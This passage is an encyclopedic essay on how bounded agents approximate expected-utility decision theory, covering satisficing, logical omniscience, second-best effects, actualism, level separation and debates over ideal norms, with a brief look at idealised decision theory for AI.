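# Bounded Implementation of Idealised Decision Theory: How Approximating the Optimal Rule Goes Wrong

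## The ideal rule and the computation that stands in for it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, firm, animal or computer program) should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. It centres on an ideal decision rule, which defines mathematically which choice is best given the agent's beliefs and preferences, regardless of how hard that choice is to work out. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

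Economists have built models of markets on this rule, and artificial intelligence researchers have long used it to define what a program should aim at. But no physical agent can follow it exactly except in very small problems. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, runs a simpler computation instead. The computation and the rule often agree closely enough that the difference doesn't matter. Sometimes the computation yields a choice that looks absurd, and then it helps to know whether the problem lies in the rule, the numbers that went into it, or the agent's calculation.

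### The rule in one line

Let P(s) be the probability that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) the utility of what happens if the agent takes option a in that state. Then

EU(a) = P(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) × u(a, sₙ)

and the rule is to take an option whose EU is at least as high as every other option's.

The distributor in Suppes's *The Measurement of Belief* has to order his loaves of bread before he knows the weather. An order of 700 loaves brings him $21.00 whether or not it rains. An order of 900 brings $26.50 on a dry day and $17.00 on a wet one. Suppose he puts the probability of rain at 0.3 and, for simplicity, counts each dollar as one unit of utility:

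EU(700) = 0.3 × 21.00 + 0.7 × 21.00 = 21.00

EU(900) = 0.3 × 17.00 + 0.7 × 26.50 = 23.65

He should order 900 loaves. If the probability of rain were above about 0.58, 700 would be the better of these two orders. Suppes's table also has an order of 800 loaves, worth $24.00 in dry weather and $19.00 in wet. At a rain probability of 0.57, this order has the highest expected value, $21.15, compared with $21.09 for 900 loaves and $21.00 for 700. A distributor who considered only 700 and 900 would therefore lose about six cents in expected value.

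The best-known argument for averaging the outcomes, rather than looking at the worst case, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences between gambles are complete and free of cycles, that no gamble is infinitely better than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order. If these conditions hold, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not cover how a person comes to have preferences that fit this pattern.

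### What exact implementation takes

A machine that followed the ideal rule exactly would first need a complete list of its options. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone walking to the shop for soap. At any point on the way she could turn round, start running, check her shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and many of these acts would lead to quite different futures. A real machine considers only a short list of options, often acts that have worked before. If the list leaves out a good option, no later step in the process can recover it.

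The machine also needs a probability for every proposition that bears on the outcome. The probability of "A and B" does not follow from the separate probabilities of A and B, so the machine has to store a probability for each combination of true and false propositions. It needs a utility for each combination as well. Every additional independent proposition doubles the number of combinations. Schwarz calculates that 50 logically independent propositions, which he considers an absurdly small number, produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

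Engineers get round this by assuming structure. A robot unsure of its distance from a charging station can store a bell curve, which takes two numbers, instead of a separate probability for every metre. If warm weather makes both open windows and people in the street more likely, and the two have no other connection, then the probabilities for all three can be stored as five numbers instead of seven. The reduction is far larger with more propositions. But every answer then depends on the assumption, even if it is false.

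An agent that updates exactly must revise the whole table after each observation and forget nothing. Even checking whether its present beliefs are consistent is infeasible. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that 140 independent beliefs allow about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, which a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check (the figures appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*). Real systems keep a summary of the present situation and discard the rest, or they estimate by sampling. A sampling program simulates a few thousand cases at random and counts how often the event occurs. Its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

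Evaluating consequences is even harder when they stretch over time. With 100 possible states at each moment, a sequence of ten moments has 10²⁰ possible histories. Programs therefore truncate the calculation, following only the first few steps and roughly scoring the situation they reach. They also cache results, storing them to reuse in similar cases. On Schwarz's account, human plans and habits serve much the same purpose. Someone who has decided to go to the shop keeps walking without reconsidering at each corner, unless something surprising happens.

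The final comparison of options is trivial if their values are exact. If the values are estimates, the machine picks the option with the highest estimate, which may not be the best one. If there is no time even to estimate, it guesses. Parts of this task are computationally intractable, so faster hardware only slightly extends what the machine can compute.

### Simon's bounded rationality

The economist Herbert Simon drew up a similar list of demands in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have, and two years later he named this "bounded rationality". His notation separates all the options open to an organism from the smaller set it considers, and he replaced the search for the best option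 with a search for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, a man selling a house sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and takes the first offer that meets it. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable, although $25,000 is plainly better. Simon defended it on the ground that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

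Simon also tried the idea on chess. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. Two positions are a very small test, and Simon noted that the method simplifies the problem only if a good share of won positions can be recognised as won.

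### Judging a choice and making one

Simon's observations are evidence against expected utility as a description of how people decide, but they don't settle whether it is the right test of a decision. A rule can serve as a standard for judging choices or as a procedure for making them, and it can easily suit one use and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct but are no guide to teaching children to add.

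Schwarz reads expected utility strictly as a standard for acts, which leaves open how an agent chooses them. In one of his exercises, an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which turn is better and then take it. Computing first leads to the same turn as the better of the other two options, but takes extra time and effort. Turning that way immediately therefore has higher expected utility, so by the rule, the agent should not stop to apply it. This argument works for an agent that already knows, without computing, which turn is better. A real agent may not know, and may do well to compute first.

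Simon later named the two uses in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example is choosing the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Given the prices, there is one substantively rational choice, and a shopper can make it by luck. Whether the choice is procedurally rational depends on how the shopper made it.

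An agent that uses the rule as a procedure can violate it as a standard, because time passes while the agent computes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe a kind of program that eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The standard applies to what the agent does at every instant, including while it is only thinking, so they hold that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments.

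The standard can also apply to things that represent no probabilities or utilities. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that the numbers can come from outside the agent, as when an experimenter stipulates them for a task or a biologist counts offspring. An observer can then ask how well an insect does on average without assuming that the insect calculates anything.

### A bet on a digit of pi

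Size is one obstacle to exact implementation, and the probability calculus creates another, even in a problem with a single proposition. The calculus gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and it limits how much less probable a conclusion can be than the premises that entail it. For example, if two premises each have a probability above 0.99, whatever follows from them has a probability above 0.98. An agent that always obeys the calculus therefore has to know every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

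The statistician Leonard Savage gave the problem its standard example in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The definition of pi settles every digit, so the ideal agent assigns "the digit is 7" a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

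Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £20 if the digit of pi is 7. A bounded agent has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so it can reasonably give 7 a probability of 1/10. Buying the ticket without computing the digit is then worth 0.1 × £19 − 0.9 × £1 = £1.00 on average. Computing the digit first, and buying only if it is 7, is worth 0.1 × £19 = £1.90 on average, minus the cost of the computation. If the computation costs more than 90p, the agent should buy the ticket without computing the digit. This reasoning is sensible, but it starts from a probability of 1/10, and the theory allows only 0 or 1.

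Ian Hacking, who took up the problem in the same year, observed that it concerns logical consequence in general, not just pi. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that trying to do so would end in paradox but could not prove it. Later theorists have made several attempts at a theory of reasoning without logical omniscience.

In 1971 I. J. Good, a statistician who had been writing since 1952 about the time and effort that thinking takes, drew a distinction relevant to Savage's question. Type I rationality is the maximisation of expected utility. Type II, in the definition that Russell and Subramanian quote, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The bettor who buys the ticket blind falls short of type I but may well satisfy type II. Good applied the idea to chess, where a program short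 of time has to choose which lines of play to examine as well as which move to make. But choosing the best lines to examine is also a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian respond by judging whole programs instead of single deliberations, a standard they call bounded optimality.

### Three kinds of error

When an agent chooses badly, the fault can lie in any of three places. A rule error is a fault in the rule itself. Suppose a commuter has two roads to work, and one of them is faster on a random 70% of mornings. She takes that road on a random 70% of days and the other on the rest. She ends up on the faster road 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always taking the road that is usually faster would raise this to 70%. Her figures are right and she follows her rule faithfully, so the fault is in the rule, which matches her choices to the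 odds.

An input error occurs when an agent applies a sound rule to the wrong probabilities, values or model. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that television pictures of a wrecked airliner lead people to overestimate the risk of flying. A viewer who then cancels a flight may be maximising expected utility correctly, but using too high a probability of a crash.

A computation error is a failure to apply the rule correctly to sound inputs. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, but hardly anyone could work it out in time. Forgetting the soap is also a computation error, since the shopper wanted it and knew where it was. By this definition, the bettor who gives a digit of pi a probability of 1/10 commits one too, though it does little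 harm and is well worth making.

We cannot always tell from behaviour alone which kind of error has occurred. Simon reports the same figures as in the commuter's case from a laboratory task in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% the other. They scored 58%, but could have scored 70% by always predicting the more common symbol. On his account, they behaved as if the sequence had a pattern and tried to extrapolate it. That would make theirs an input error, a false model of the sequence, even though their guesses look like those of someone with a bad rule. The same three headings apply to every absurd choice discussed below, and in several cases the main dispute is over which one fits.

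## Philosophical arguments on whether coming closer to the ideal helps

An ideal that no agent can reach might still be useful in two ways. A designer could define the ideal exactly and then look for a program that does nearly as well with less computation, or an agent could try to correct its departures from the ideal one at a time. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute both ideas, mostly with arguments and hypothetical cases.

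### Solving the problem on an unlimited computer first

People who favour starting from the ideal often point to computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first paper on the subject, which described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could complete it. Shannon then turned to programs that could run, which look a few moves ahead and score the positions they reach, for example by counting the pieces. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

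Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, calls the first half of this method unbounded analysis. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem if it had unlimited computing power. He claims that anyone who cannot describe even that program is confused about what the problem involves, and that faster computers won't resolve the confusion.

He illustrates this with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. Poe was right about the Turk, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess player can answer a move in many ways. Poe had found the feature that makes chess hard to compute, but he lacked the idea of searching through the possible replies.

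Having to describe a program, even one that nobody could run, also exposes empty definitions. A theorist might define the ideal chess move as the one with the greatest "goodness" and represent goodness with a Greek letter. A programmer who tried to program this would get stuck on the function that computes goodness.

Unbounded analysis has its own pitfalls. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. It is also easy to assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, an agent deciding whether to build a more capable successor could, with unlimited computing power, simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be bigger than its successor, and the analysis leaves out the original question of how to judge a system whose actions one cannot predict in detail.

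Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply the argument to decision-making in general. They hold that someone who cannot formally state what it means to find the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. (A heuristic is a shortcut that ignores some information or skips some reasoning.) They are concerned with AI systems that may face situations their programmers neither tested nor imagined.

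They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to try to evolve an oscillating circuit. On a simulated board, the algorithm would have evolved one. On real hardware, it instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Someone who looked only at the output could have mistaken this for success, but predicting when such a device will stop working requires knowing why it works.

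Soares and Fallenstein argue that the one-line rule of expected utility is incomplete, so it is not the formal statement they want. The rule compares what would happen under each option. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one of its options, and the rule does not define what "would happen" if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the two standard ways of filling this gap recommend bad actions in some cases, which belong with the formal counterexamples below. They also consider that developers may need robust heuristics before the theory is complete.

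### Doubts about starting from the ideal

People who cite the history of chess programs draw too strong a conclusion from it. Shannon's perfect program left out several ideas that later programs needed, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. An unbounded solution was therefore far from sufficient for building those programs. It is harder to say whether it was necessary, because programmers had it from the start. Chess is also a favourable case, since its rules define exactly what counts as winning.

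Russell and Subramanian suspect, more specifically, that a program designed to return the rational choice eventually is a poor starting point for finding the best program a given machine can run. Researchers had designed such programs and then tried to speed them up, following the AI pioneer John McCarthy's view that the field should first find out what programs could do in principle and attend to practical performance later. Russell and Subramanian call their belief "unproven", but it is plausible. In a game, a program that works through every line of play in order may have nothing useful to offer when its time runs out, while a program built around rough scores always has some move ready.

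Russell and Subramanian also doubt that AI researchers would have taken this route if they had known how hard the exact computations were. They conclude that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached a similar view by thinking about how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students.

Other sceptics argue that the newer theories of idealised agents do little to explain AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and that ordinary machine learning is a better guide to both. They expect the same to be true of the first very powerful AI systems, because developers will probably build those from large neural networks before anyone has finished the theory.

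Defenders reply that older theories of ideal choice, including probability theory and game theory, strongly influenced how people learned to build such programs. Much of this disagreement is about whether the newer work will succeed as well, and soon enough to matter. The sceptics accept that a more capable agent should be harder to exploit through inconsistent preferences, but they deny that it must work by calculating the expected utility of every action. This is again the difference between a standard for judging choices and a procedure for making them.

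Some researchers who use unbounded analysis address part of the criticism by considering only idealised programs that are limits of programs a real computer could run, so that adding computing power brings the real program closer to the ideal one. Their critics would rather start with a finite agent and let its resources grow only at the last step. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave similar advice about infinite sets in probability theory, where he attributed many paradoxes to taking the limit too early.

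### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even if the ideal is clear, an agent that can achieve only part of it may do worse by trying. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, in their theory of the second best. An economy is efficient only if several conditions all hold. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot hold, the best attainable arrangement usually departs from the others too, so it is generally not best for governments to secure the remaining conditions.

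Suppose, for example, that a country charges a £5 tariff on each unit of a good, wherever it comes from. One foreign supplier charges £10 and another charges £12, so buyers choose the first and pay £15 rather than £17. The government then abolishes the tariff for the second supplier only, and buyers switch because they can now pay £12. The country used to send £10 abroad for each unit and keep the £5 tariff, but now it sends £12 abroad. It has moved nearer to free trade, but if it buys the same quantity as before, it loses £2 a unit.

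The general pattern appears in a small formula. Let the value of a program depend on two settings, x and y:

V = 10 − 4(x − y)² − (y − 1)²

The ideal is x = 1 and y = 1, which gives V = 10. Suppose a hardware limit holds x at 0. If y is also 0, V is 9. Moving y to its ideal value of 1 reduces V to 6. The best choice is y = 0.2, which gives 9.2. The harm comes from the term 4(x − y)², which penalises any mismatch between the settings. With V = 10 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)² instead, moving y to 1 would help whatever the value of x. Partly imitating an ideal is therefore risky when its parts have to fit together, though it is safe when they contribute independently.

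The parts can also be successive acts of the same person. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 5 if he declines, because someone else will then write a worse one, and −10 if he accepts and never writes it. If he accepts, he will in fact keep putting the work off and never write it.

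An ideal agent in his position would accept. Jackson and Pargetter argue that Procrastinate ought to decline, because accepting would lead to −10. More generally, if p is the probability that he would write the review, accepting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Accepting is worth more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. A slightly less lazy professor, with p at 0.6, should still decline, since accepting would be worth only 2.

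Philosophers call Jackson and Pargetter's position actualism, because it judges an option by what the agent would actually do next. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his laziness stands in the way. They object that actualism lets people escape obligations by being unreliable. Both sides agree that he should accept and write, but they disagree about whether he should therefore accept. The actualist answer is the useful one for someone designing a program, because a chess program that copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but cannot find the moves that justify it loses its queen for nothing.

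Procrastinate could make either of two mistakes in accepting. He might accept because he falsely expects to write the review, which is an input error. Or he might know he won't write it but accept because an ideal agent would, in which case his rule is at fault. "Do what an ideal agent would do now" is a different rule from maximising expected utility, and here it gives a worse result.

### Measuring the distance

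Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that an agent cannot simply try to reduce its distance from ideal behaviour, because it would first have to compute the ideal behaviour to measure that distance. Adopting only parts of the ideal policy can leave the agent worse off than before.

Checking for consistency is easier, but may not show what to change. Suppose someone values a prospect at 4.2 units of expected utility. She then divides it into two cases that cannot both occur and values them at 1.1 and 3.4, or 4.5 in total. At least one of her three numbers is wrong. Most people would trust the more detailed estimates and raise the total to 4.5, but lowering one of the parts by 0.3 would restore consistency equally well. Similarly, people who notice that an act conflicts with their beliefs tend to change the act, though sometimes the belief is wrong. Demski thinks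 many of these habits are sensible and would like a theory that explains when they are right.

He also wants standards of rationality that limited agents can fully meet. Computer scientists already have such standards. They call a sorting algorithm optimal if, apart from a constant factor, no other algorithm can sort long lists in fewer steps, and many ordinary programs meet this standard.

Demski thinks that a good theory of approximation sometimes makes the original ideal less important. One example comes from game theory, where players are in equilibrium when none can gain by changing strategy alone. Most games have several equilibria, and the definition does not specify how players would reach one. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if players learn from repeated play and their forecasts are calibrated, so that events they forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, their play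 converges to a type of equilibrium. A designer can use such a learning rule from the first round, long before play reaches equilibrium. Demski's other example is logical induction, a theory of improving beliefs about mathematics.

He also offers a counterexample. Certain theorems derive probabilities from an agent's willingness to accept any change that improves matters in some respect and worsens them in none. A real agent rarely finds such a change, so it needs something like probabilities to weigh the drawbacks of the changes it does find, even though one might conclude from the theorems that it only needs to look for changes without drawbacks.

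Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have partly answered the worry about approximation, for the special case of degrees of belief. They ask which ways of becoming less incoherent bring a guaranteed benefit. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, when the two should add up to 1. One way to measure the pair's inaccuracy is to take each probability's distance from the truth (1 for the true statement, 0 for the false one), square it and add the results. One way to measure incoherence is by a sure loss. At these probabilities she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she would spend £1.20 to receive £1. The table compares her starting point with three revisions.

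| Rain / no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Sure loss on the two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 20p |
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 10p |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | none |

Lowering both numbers equally moves her straight towards the nearest coherent pair, and every step makes her more accurate whatever the weather. Lowering only the second number also makes her coherent, but leaves her less accurate than before if the day is dry. De Bona and Staffel showed more generally that, with suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, certain ways of reducing incoherence guarantee a reduction in inaccuracy.

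This shows that getting closer to an unattainable ideal can be worthwhile in itself, if it is done in the right way. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the new beliefs, but not every choice based on them. She would pay 55p for the rain ticket at 0.6 but refuse it at 0.5, and would then miss a profit of 45p if it rained. She also has to find the nearest coherent beliefs, which is easy with two statements but can be very hard with many.

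### Sensible procedures that lead to bad acts

Most limited agents use a shortcut that works well enough instead of trying to approximate the ideal calculation, and the shortcut occasionally selects an act that looks irrational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. His example is a traveller who needs a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She uses Simon's satisficing, looking at hotels one by one and booking the first that meets all four conditions.

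Her method treats a room at $149 the same as one at $1. It ignores anything she left off the list, such as a rewards programme. It also doesn't let a strength in one respect make up for a shortfall in another, so she will refuse a room without breakfast even if the money saved would buy her the best breakfast in town. She may therefore reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind.

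How we classify her mistake depends on what we take her rule to be. If it is "book the first room that meets the list", she followed it perfectly, and the mistake is in the rule, which leaves out things she cares about. If satisficing is her way of approximating expected utility, she made a computation error, because she had seen both rooms before she booked.

Thorstad still thinks her procedure may have been rational. Shortcuts often strike a better balance between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. Some exact calculations are beyond human ability, so it makes no sense to require them. And in some settings, simple rules reliably outperform complex ones even when effort doesn't matter. The economist Frank Knight accepted the apparent contradiction in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort, but most philosophers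 would like to avoid saying that.

The usual response is to judge the act by Simon's procedural rationality, which makes the booking rational if satisficing was a sensible way to choose. Thorstad objects that we would then have to give the same verdict on the act, the reasoning behind it and the control of that reasoning. He illustrates the objection with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, because they treat "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00". The right answer is 5 cents, since with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

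Psychologists first thought that people who get this wrong fail to monitor their own thinking. Thorstad cites later evidence against this view. People take longer over problems with a tempting wrong answer than over similar problems without one, and they feel less sure of their answers. They also tend not to make the same error when the experimenter changes the numbers. So their control over their reasoning may be sound even though they make this error.

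An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a person's quick method fails on one problem in 50, and she loses 20 units of value for each mistake and 1 for each careful check. Over 50 problems, she would lose 50 units by checking every answer but only 20 by checking none. If she cannot tell in advance which problem is the tricky one, she does better not to check, and she will get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. On the procedural view, her answer of 10 cents is then rational, and so is a bet on it, which Thorstad finds hard to accept.

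A follower of Simon could say that the answer is false but not irrational, like a wrong turning that a traveller takes because of a misprinted map. But the traveller lacked information, while the person doing the puzzle had everything she needed, and this difference favours Thorstad. The two sides could still agree about how she should have spent her time and disagree only about whether to call her answer "irrational".

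Another response is to lower the standard for acts. Someone choosing among dozens of vinegars can quickly find a good one, and it seems excessive to require the best. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if it is good enough. His example is a woman selling her house who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but declines because she is content with a lower one. Unlike Simon's house seller, she can't justify her choice by uncertainty about later offers. Thorstad points out that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He adds that people who discover errors of this kind usually want to correct them, which would make little sense if rationality required only that an act be good enough.

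Thorstad's third argument against lowering the standard is less convincing. In his example, a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food and electricity that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks she divided her attention rationally, but he also thinks her family can blame her for the loan, and concludes that taking it was irrational. This assumes that people deserve blame only for irrational acts. Many people would also excuse her because she had no attention to spare.

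His own proposal, level separation, applies the full standard of maximising expected utility separately to acts, to procedures and to the choice of procedures. If the best room is worth 100 units to the hotel guest, the one she books is worth 80, and the effort of comparing every hotel would reduce her total by 30, then her booking is irrational. A room worth 20 more was available, and the effort of finding it doesn't count when judging an act. That effort does count when judging a procedure, so satisficing was rational, because it brought her 80 and the thorough search would have left her with 70.

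This removes the contradiction, since the two verdicts concern different things. But it doesn't help the guest much. She is told that her booking was irrational, but every method that would reliably have avoided it takes more effort than it is worth. Thorstad answers that theorists should give procedures at least as much attention as acts. This change of emphasis can have practical consequences. Someone might think it fair for people to lose their homes only through their own irrational choices. He would then consider the mother's eviction fair if he judged her by her loan, but unfair, unless someone rehoused her, if he judged her by how she divided her attention.

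### Deciding how to decide

Judging procedures raises a further problem, because an agent also has to choose its procedure. Thorstad's example is a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description, which he labels D₀, her options are amounts of money. But she could also think before choosing an amount, so a fuller description, D₁, includes the ways of thinking about it. She could first consider which way of thinking to use, which gives D₂, and so on without end.

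Suppose, using invented figures, that acting on her first guess would cost her £500 compared with saving the ideal amount. An evening's thought costs £50 and reduces the loss to £100, for a total of £150. Spending another £50 on choosing a better method would reduce the loss to £80 but raise the total to £180, so she should think for one evening and stop. However, she would have to investigate the value of thinking to know these figures, and that also has a cost.

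Economists, including Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser in 1988 and Barton Lipman in 1991, have tried to treat the whole series as one problem. In models like Lipman's, the theorist keeps adding levels, typically uncountably many, until further levels make no difference. The agent should then take the best option in the resulting problem, and whatever that option leads to counts as rational. Other theorists look for convergence, where rational choice at every level above a certain point eventually leads to the same act.

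These solutions may not exist, or may not be worth having. Thorstad reports Mongin's 2000 result, in which a solution exists only if the agent's procedure returns the same act in every state of the world, and so ignores all evidence. An uncountable hierarchy is also an odd description of what a limited agent faces, since the effort of thinking about each further level rises quickly and the benefit soon dwindles. In 1991 Holly Smith asked whether deciding how to decide creates a regress at all, and philosophers have given different accounts of what the problem is.

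The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and satisficing. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop somewhere, but doesn't see how satisficing explains why. A satisficer needs a standard for what is good enough, an order in which to look at options and a rule for revising her standard, and she could deliberate about each of these.

Good's type II rationality faces the same regress, since the agent has to find the best possible deliberation for each decision. Russell and Subramanian stop the regress within the program by judging whole programs instead. A program can then control its deliberation by a method that doesn't have to be justified again for each decision, although the designer still needs a lot of computation to search for a good program.

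Level separation offers a different solution. According to Thorstad, an agent faces several separate problems, each with its own answer. There is a best amount to save, a best way of thinking about how much to save, and perhaps a best way of choosing how to think. None of these answers depends on solving the whole series. People probably face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberately control their thinking any further up. At very high levels, the best option may be to do nothing. People also don't need an explicit theory of their own reasoning, since a feeling that an answer is doubtful may be enough to make them check it.

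The solution depends on the difference between a standard and a procedure. In the example with invented figures, the actual costs and benefits make it rational to stop after one evening, whether or not the saver has worked them out. A rational choice therefore exists, but she may be unable to tell whether she has made it.

### Ideal norms and human limits

The arguments so far don't settle whether ideal norms apply to people at all. Carr (2022) says in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that they do. She writes mainly about belief, where the ideal includes logical omniscience and a perfect memory for evidence, but thinks some of her points extend to action.

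Carr answers the objection that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible by arguing that "ought" always depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00 p.m. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and follow from the same library rules. Similarly, people ought never to forget evidence, but given that they have forgotten some, their beliefs ought to fit what they remember. On Carr's view, ideal and ordinary norms share one ranking of better and worse but take different human limits for granted.

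If so, studying the part of the ranking that people can reach might seem enough. The economist Amartya Sen made this point about political theory, observing that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr answers that the lower part of the ranking depends heavily on convention. She imagines a man who looks at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately infers that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved this theorem, so the inference can never lead from truth to falsehood. An ideal reasoner could make the same inference, but most people would call the man's a lucky guess.

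Carr argues that people use judgements of rationality to decide whose word to trust. For that purpose, a community needs a short list of inferences its members can recognise, and several lists would serve equally well. A person who sticks to the accepted list will sometimes be further from the ideal than he could have been. Carr concludes that the second-best state of belief need not be the one closest to the best. This conflicts with Staffel's approach, which ranks beliefs by their distance from the ideal, but Carr suggests that the two may be compatible, since she describes the norms people have and Staffel may be describing norms they should adopt.

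She also doubts that there is a principled way to say which limits excuse a person. People ordinarily make allowances for a limited memory and slow thinking, but not for wishful thinking or an inflated view of their own driving. She argues that these biases are just as common as the other limits, and that practice can improve memory as well as reduce bias.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that cognitive science already distinguishes a mind's architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and processes it supports. For example, the capacity of working memory is part of the architecture, but its current contents are not. Thorstad proposes that we hold a person's architecture fixed and ask how well she uses it. Slow processing then counts as an excuse, but overconfidence does not, because the same mind could have reached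 a more accurate belief from the same evidence.

This handles most of Carr's examples, but some need further sorting. Limited memory capacity is architectural, for example, but forgetting a partner's birthday is not. Thorstad concedes that his boundary may not be perfectly sharp, but adds that philosophers accept other distinctions without sharp boundaries, such as that between culpable and innocent ignorance. He says that convention comes from the theory of trust that Carr uses, and that a theory of limited agents can do without it. Such a theory could require people to form beliefs in whatever way makes those beliefs most accurate, given their abilities.

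That requirement is itself a kind of ideal. Thorstad distinguishes two things philosophers mean by the word. One is a description of a perfect state, such as complete certainty about everything one believes, which people may try to approach. The other is a standard for judging a particular belief or process directly, for example by whether a more accurate method was available to the person. Such a standard avoids the difficulties of partial imitation because it ranks the options the agent has, regardless of how closely they resemble a perfect agent's.

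Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and is not there to guide anyone. The idealisation helps to explain real behaviour when the differences between real and ideal deciders are small enough to ignore. He thinks we should not copy ideal deciders or try to become more like them, because much of what they do makes sense only for agents without our limits. Professor Procrastinate's case fits this view well, since accepting the review is sensible only for someone who will write it. The rain example fits less well, because moving straight towards coherence improved a person's accuracy whatever the weather, even though they had not yet reached the ideal.

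## Proofs that the ideal cannot be computed or cheaply approximated

How close an agent can get to the ideal depends partly on how much computation the ideal takes. There are proofs about this as well as arguments. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

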